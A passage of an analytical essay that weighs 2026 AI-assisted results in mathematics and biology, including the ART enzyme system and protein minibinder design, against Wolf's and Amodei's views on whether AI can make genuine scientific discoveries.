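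The result also shows how precisely people had posed the question. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that it was as fast as any possible one, up to a constant factor, but they didn't know how fast that was. If the new algorithm, like theirs, works only by comparing edge weights, then theirs has always run in linear time.

### A record for elliptic curves

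An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$. One solution is $x = 3$, $y = 5$. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at $x = 1.29$, $y = 0.383$, another solution in fractions. Repeating such steps produces infinitely many more. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to produce infinite families of solutions this way, and for this curve it is 1.

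Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

This is close to what Wolf means by filling gaps, because the searches extended a known method and left the main question open. They also show how valuable such work can be, since the record had risen only from 28 to 29 in the 18 years after 2006.

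### New objects and mistaken experts

Some other results of 2026 fit Wolf's description less well. In 2002, Subhash Khot posed the Unique Games conjecture, which concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the other. He conjectured that it is extremely hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can.

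Proofs in this area often rely on codes, which store information with so much repetition that a test can detect errors by reading a few bits. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that OpenAI's model, while answering an old question, had invented "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the standard ones, through a "crazy recursive construction". She still thought there might be a proof with a more natural code.

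AI also found an object that an influential 1996 paper had claimed could not exist, Quanta Magazine reports. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. One of them expects the discovery to lead to a "little bit of a zoo" as others generalise it, which would be a small version of the new territory Wolf asks for. However, the model may have found the object simply by looking for it, without weighing the paper's argument and rejecting it.

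OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication contradicted a more widely held belief. Multiplying two $n \times n$ grids of numbers by the school method takes about $n^3$ steps. Volker Strassen found in the late 1960s that about $n^{2.81}$ are enough, and theorists have since tried to find the lowest possible exponent, $\omega$. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that $\omega$ was 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4.

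Wolf wanted a machine that could ask whether everyone is wrong. In this case a machine showed that many experts were wrong, but this is unusually easy in mathematics. An invalid proof fails however many people believe its conclusion, so a system that searches for valid proofs does not need to be willing to defy consensus. In most sciences, the evidence against a popular belief is less decisive.

| Result | Who posed the question | Source of the method | What people did | New concepts |
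|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge's analogy and Claude's ideas, building on Stepanov | Chose the problem and guided the work | No new kind of mathematics identified so far |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Aaronson and Ambainis, 2009 | PSI's system | Built and ran the system | Unclear; the answer was the expected one |
| Minimum spanning tree | Computer scientists, decades ago | 6.2 Astra | Verified, simplified and clarified | Unclear |
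| Unique Games conjecture | Khot, 2002 | OpenAI's AI | Began deciphering the proof after its release | A new code |
| Elliptic-curve rank | Number theorists | Elkies's technique of 2006 | Ran AI-assisted searches | None; it extends a known technique |

### Questions that models chose

People posed every question in the table. The closest to an exception came in August 2026, when Jarred Sumner asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not prove it but found a different result, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct". The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude raised the share proven to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%.

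Claude also volunteered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The paper (Claude, 2026) credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and Claude with the argument. Moving from an impossible problem to a worthwhile easier one is a research skill, which Chandra and colleagues found weak in the agents they used for physics. But the easier problem was not new, since mathematicians had been trying to raise this percentage for decades.

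Models may be posing better questions than these cases suggest. Companies test their systems on famous conjectures because everybody will recognise success, and journalists report the results for the same reason. A good question from a model would not yet be famous and might get little attention for years.

The concentration on famous problems leads to some duplicated effort. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture from the 1970s that the permanent of a large grid of numbers is far harder to calculate than the determinant. The permanent resembles the determinant but has only plus signs, so for a two-by-two grid the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. The two proofs gave different bounds on the difficulty, but both companies worked on the same question. As AI becomes better at answering questions, choosing one that nobody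 else is working on becomes more valuable, which strengthens Wolf's argument for problem finding.

### How the results bear on each argument

Wolf claimed that LLMs had not created new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. That is no longer true. He could still call the quasi-Riemann proof "manifold filling", since it joined existing ideas. But if filling gaps can settle questions this important, the phrase no longer describes a serious limitation.

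The results also involved no obvious break from current trends. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post that a general model, not specially tuned for mathematics, had solved an eight-decade-old problem from Paul Erdős without human input. The mathematician Noga Alon called the solution "spectacular".

Mathematics is a favourable case for Amodei, because few of the limits he lists on the value of extra intelligence apply there. One discovery also led quickly to another, as he expects of major discoveries. Alpöge's timeline begins with an idea that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the full proof on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

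Questions and answers are also harder to separate in mathematics than Wolf suggests. Physics World agrees with him that posing problems takes a broader set of skills than solving them, but adds that a solution sometimes requires new structures or tools, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem. An answer to an old question can therefore open a new field, if other people can use what the solver invented.

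Whether they can depends on understanding the proofs. Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that proofs have always stood in for the real goal of mathematics, human understanding, and proposes giving academic credit for explanations that make clear where an idea comes from. Tao wants more effort spent finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett reports. Alpöge expects others to simplify his argument massively. If they find a method in those 17 million lines that number theorists apply elsewhere, the proof could still meet the rest of Wolf's standard, though people would have done part of the work of opening the new area.

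## Evidence from biology laboratories and working scientists

Amodei's forecast is about biology, where no program can check an idea the way Lean checks a proof. In spring 2026 his company, Anthropic, formed a research group with its own laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area to see whether AI could speed up the discovery of new molecular tools. The company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the group's first result on 23 September and links to his 2024 essay. The discovery resembles the first step towards CRISPR, his favourite example, so it is the closest anyone has come to testing his forecast on that example.

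### How the agents found the repeats

Anthropic's scientists gave Claude the single task of searching a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use them to defend themselves against viruses.

The scientists had chosen a promising place to look. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains that microbes often keep the gene for a reverse transcriptase next to a partner gene and a stretch of DNA that produces RNA but no protein. A search around these genes therefore has a fair chance of finding a system with several parts.

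Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. One agent running Claude Mythos 5 planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed the work. The agents could also open new tasks. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, without human input, they collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partners and filed 19 reports for people to read.

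The important report came from a side investigation. One agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme from a jumbo phage, a bacteria-infecting virus with a very large genome. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed its report.

A conventional program would probably have missed the pattern, because it sorts sequences by features a biologist has listed in advance. Biologists find other oddities by looking through the results themselves, but the databases double in size every four years. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether an LLM could do this instead. They traced what the agent noticed to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

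Pre-training may well explain those signals, because a model that recognises a repeated passage can easily predict the rest of it. If so, the stage of training that Wolf blames for conventional answers also taught the model to spot this anomaly.

The agent had an advantage over Ishino and his colleagues, who had no reason in 1987 to think that evenly spaced repeats mattered. Its model had been trained on text about CRISPR, which gave it good reason to treat such repeats as important. A biologist who knew about CRISPR would have had the same hint when looking at the same page of DNA.

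### What the laboratory has tested

Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene whose role nobody knows, and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long. In CRISPR, the array stores short guides that determine which DNA the system cuts. ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays, such as the gene for the cutting protein Cas9.

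Repeats this long do not arise by coincidence. Two unrelated stretches of random DNA agree at 20 letters in a row with probability

$$4^{-20} \approx 10^{-12},$$

or about one in a trillion. But cells sometimes duplicate DNA by mistake when they copy it, so a repeat can have a definite cause and still have no use. The agent could establish that the pattern was real just by reading. Finding out whether it does anything required experiments.

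Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published measurements from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. A virus is unlikely to make so much of something useless, so the array probably matters to the phage.

According to Constantin, the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it does anything with these RNAs. Anthropic still described the system's function as unknown when it updated its announcement in late October.

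The hope that ART could become a gene-editing tool comes from its resemblance to a handful of known systems. Anthropic says these are the only ones that combine the same features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* that the researchers think it is worth testing whether the RNAs guide the enzyme to a target, but that nobody can yet conclude that ART edits genes. Amodei also wrote that any use in biotechnology was not yet clear.

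### Who found it, and whether it is a discovery

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team already knew about the system. He said that he had first come across these enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022 and that his team had studied them since, nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published anything. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) collects his remarks and those of Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, who said that many people in the field knew about these systems.

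Mestre's team had also regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those conversations. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

By October Mestre's argument had shifted somewhat. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he told CNN the two findings were essentially the same, but that he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He said he could not prove that it had, and thought it more plausible that the search had relied on a good deal of earlier knowledge and human direction. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

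The session records show the agent working from the DNA itself, which is evidence against the idea that Claude was repeating something it had been told. The records do not quite rule that out, since a model that had learned about jumbotrons might be more likely to look at that stretch of DNA. Anthropic could settle most of the doubt cheaply by planting artificial arrays beside genes that nobody has studied, rerunning the search, and counting how many the agents report.

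If Claude did find ART independently, the achievement is only slightly diminished by Mestre having found it first, but biology gained much less from it. Several specialists had reached the same point, so this looks like another of the simultaneous discoveries that Ogburn and Thomas collected. The main benefit so far is that anyone can now read about a system that only a few people knew of.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a biologist's widely shared post, which argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota made the same point to CNN, saying the results show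 neither gene editing nor a mechanism.

Feng Zhang, who helped turn CRISPR into a tool, reviewed the work before the announcement and was more favorable, calling it "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study. His comment is compatible with the criticism, since a finding can deserve study because nobody understands it.

The word "autonomous" is also open to question. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that its scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. Yoon and colleagues describe a larger human role. The search ran without people, but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code", as Bot Mutiny quotes them. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them. Amodei credited the find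 mostly, but not entirely, to Claude.

People chose the enzyme family and the database, and they directed the work after the search. During the search, an agent flagged something nobody had asked about as worth attention. This is a small example of problem finding, which Wolf said in 2025 that models were very bad at.

### How far ART has come along CRISPR's path

The table sets ART beside the main steps in CRISPR's history.

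| Step | CRISPR | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices odd repeats | 1987 | By 2025 (Mestre's team, unpublished); 2026 (Claude) |
| Researchers find short RNAs made from the array | 2002 | 2026 |
| A first good clue to its purpose | 2005 | None yet |
| An experiment shows its function | 2007 | None yet |
| Somebody suggests using it to edit genes | 2008 | 2026, as a possibility |
| Researchers cut DNA at a place they choose | 2012 | None yet |
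| Researchers edit human cells | 2013 | None yet |

Claude has repeated the first step, and human scientists in Anthropic's laboratory have confirmed the second, but none of the steps that made CRISPR important has happened yet.

Biologists suggested editing genes with CRISPR only after they knew what it did in bacteria, but people suggested the same use for ART almost at once. Wolf counts the idea of putting CRISPR to a new use as a paradigm shift. Since CRISPR's success, gene editing has become the first use people think of when they see repeats beside an enzyme. Suggesting it for ART also takes little work, because nobody has yet shown that the idea is right.

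Anthropic compares ART with other odd finds that became tools. Restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific short sequences, came from bacterial immune systems and launched the biotechnology industry. Taq polymerase, which copies DNA at high temperatures, came from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring and made modern DNA copying practical. But biologists knew what both enzymes did before turning them into tools. The examples are also all successes, so they can't show how often odd finds become useful.

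Work on a related enzyme gives an idea of what the missing step involves. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* describes DRT10, a bacterial defence system that also pairs a reverse transcriptase with RNA that codes for no protein. The researchers showed that the system protects bacteria from viruses and that its enzyme uses the RNA to make DNA with a repeating sequence. They also identified which features of the RNA control the repeats, and connected the enzyme to telomerase, which maintains the ends of our chromosomes. These findings required more than noticing a pattern, and the link to telomerase shows how explaining an oddity can produce a new idea as well as a tool.

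Biologists took 20 years to find CRISPR's function, but they have far more data now, so finding ART's may take much less time. If they find it within a year or two and ART proves useful, Amodei will have a good example of a compressed discovery. If ART is one more way for a virus to fight bacteria, the agents' discovery will be real but fairly minor, like most discoveries in biology.

### Designing proteins that bind

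Claude has done better in biology when people have set the problem. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug designers often start by looking for a molecule that sticks to a chosen target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes a test in which two models designed minibinders, small proteins that latch onto a target. Specialists have historically needed weeks or months for each one.

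Anthropic gave the models a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to design proteins, internet access, and computing time to run specialist design programs that anyone can download. The models chose where on each target a protein should attach, generated candidates, revised them, and picked 30 for each target. Staff approved access requests and kept the computers running but gave no scientific advice. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and tested whether they bound to their targets.

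| Campaign | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Typical campaign today | 10 to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, separate 24-hour sessions for each target | 35.1% |

In total, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, and the models succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together and the results were inconclusive.

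The 14 out of 15 is less informative than it sounds. If every design had the ordinary chance of about 12.5%, the probability that at least one of 30 would bind is

$$1 - (1 - 0.125)^{30} \approx 0.98.$$

An average campaign would therefore also succeed on nearly every target if all targets were equally hard, but some are harder than others, and Claude's success rate ranged from 0 to 90% across targets. None of its 90 designs was confirmed to bind to maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein whose smooth surface offers little to hold on to.

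The hit rates are better evidence, but Anthropic took the typical figure from a public collection of results on a different mix of targets, so part of the gap could come from Mythos Preview having easier targets. A comparison on a single target avoids this problem. For the protein RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound when it worked on one target at a time, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an Adaptyv Bio competition. Its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the competition's winner, which had beaten 244 other entries.

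The hardest target for which a model designed working binders was TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation and that the drug Humira blocks. Several expert groups had struggled to design binders for it. Opus 4.8 designed several that worked, including some that bound the human, monkey and mouse versions, while the generally more capable Mythos Preview failed. Anthropic does not know why. Like Wen and colleagues' results with mixed models, this suggests that using only copies of the best model would miss things that other models find.

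Wolf could accept these results without changing his argument. People chose the targets, and a laboratory could test whether each protein bound to its target, so the task was like an exam question, though it took unusually long to mark. But nobody knew the answers beforehand, and Claude answered about twice as reliably as the specialists did on average.

Slow laboratory testing is the more serious problem for Amodei. The models finished in one or two days, but the tests still took weeks. If design used to take eight weeks and testing took four, cutting design to two days would reduce the total from 84 days to 30, making the work 2.8 times as fast. Even instant design would make it only three times as fast.

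Minibinders are also not a standard kind of drug, as Anthropic acknowledges, and even for standard kinds, finding a molecule that binds tightly is only the start of developing a medicine.

### Hypotheses from other developers' systems

Designing a molecule for a chosen target takes less originality than proposing how something in nature works. Google's AI Co-Scientist, a group of LLM agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, made a famous proposal of this kind in 2025.

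José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study pieces of bacterial DNA that hijack viruses to spread. They had spent years working out how one family of these pieces gets into so many species of bacteria. They found that the pieces build their own shells but take tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria each piece can enter. Before publishing this, they put the question to the Co-Scientist, which gave the same explanation as its top hypothesis within two days.

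Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* presents the scientists' side. The scientists ran their experiments before using the system and had not published them, so it could not have influenced the experiments or read the result. That makes this a fair test of whether an AI can reach a correct explanation. But the system had access to the group's 2023 paper about these pieces taking phage tails. The missing step was to realise that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. The scientists also knew, when they framed the question, that it had a good answer and which facts were relevant, and a biologist without that knowledge has a much harder job.

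In another test of the Co-Scientist, Yuan Guan, Gary Peltz and colleagues at Stanford asked it for new ways to treat liver scarring before they ran their experiments. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), they report that it suggested three kinds of target, all of which affect how cells switch genes on and off. Drugs against two of the three reduced scarring in small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

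FutureHouse, the research organisation whose head told McCarty about the faulty gasket, went further with a system called Robin. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells in the eye clear away debris. It suggested drugs and an experiment to compare them, and people ran the experiment. After analysing the results, Robin recommended a second round, which led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil made the cells clear more debris. Robin also proposed an experiment to find out why, and its analysis pointed to a gene that helps cells pump out fats.

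This is a full cycle of the kind Amodei describes, with people doing the lab work. The hypothesis was right about cells in a dish, but it may not hold for patients, because many drugs that help such cells do nothing for people.

Robin also falls between Wolf's two categories. People posed the problem by choosing the disease, but Robin decided which part of it to target, which is also a choice of question. Most working biologists choose their questions at about this level. If Wolf's problem finding includes such choices, AI could already do some of it in 2025. If it includes only questions that redirect a whole field, neither Robin nor the Co-Scientist has done any, and hardly any biologists have.

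### More hypotheses than anyone can test

These cases are all showpieces that a company or its partners chose to publish, so they are weak evidence about ordinary laboratories. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about how AI had changed their work. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week.

If somebody who works 40 hours a week can do the same work in 33, the gain in speed is

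$$\frac{40}{33} \approx 1.2.$$

This is useful but far below ten, and it is only what the scientists believe. In the study that Patel raised with Amodei, programmers felt faster with AI when they were slower, and scientists could be making the same mistake. The survey came from MIT FutureTech, Google and Google DeepMind, and the last two belong to a company that sells AI.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

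A backlog grows whenever a laboratory gets ideas faster than it can test them. If a group has 10 new ideas a month and tests 8, it has 24 untested ideas after a year. If AI doubles the number of new ideas and nothing else changes, the group has 144. It still completes 8 tests a month, so it makes more progress only if it tests better ideas than before.

How much better depends on its judgment. Suppose that the true quality of ideas follows a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, and that a scientist's estimate of quality has correlation $r$ with the truth. If the scientist picks the idea that looks best out of $n$, its quality will exceed the average by about

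$$r\,\sigma\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected value of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. For 10 ideas $m_n$ is about 1.5, and for 100 it is about 2.5. Ten times as many ideas therefore improve the chosen one by about 63%, while doubling $r$ improves it by 100% without a single extra idea. If $r$ is zero, the extra ideas are worthless.

The growing backlog fits Amodei's framework, which predicts one at first. But he also expected AI to find ways around slow experiments, and the survey shows little sign of that yet. McCarty's warning that laboratory work would hold AI back looks right for now.

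The survey also poses a problem for Wolf. He considers finding questions the hard part of science, but scientists with more hypotheses than they can test don't seem to have trouble with it. He could reply that most of these hypotheses are minor variations of the sort he says he produced as a student, and that good questions are still scarce. The survey can't settle this because it counted hypotheses without assessing their quality. But if he is right, the most valuable thing an AI could contribute is a higher $r$, meaning better taste in choosing which of 144 ideas to test over the next month.

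Better organisation could remove some of the waiting in laboratories. For its August report, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's routine check of a chemical. In 23 minutes, the model worked out the compound's purity and the number of hydrogen atoms behind each signal, and its results matched the laboratory's. It also suggested the follow-up test that the laboratory had independently run. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement, although its records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for that kind of measurement. Most of the four days was queueing. An agent that is always available can shorten the queueing, but not the time that cells take to grow.

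Amodei's virtual biologist was supposed to run experiments too, but people still do all the bench work in Anthropic's laboratory. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, Amodei said Claude may one day operate the equipment, "but we aren't doing that today". The agents filed 19 reports in less than a day, and more than a month later the company's scientists were still trying to find out what the system described in one of them does.
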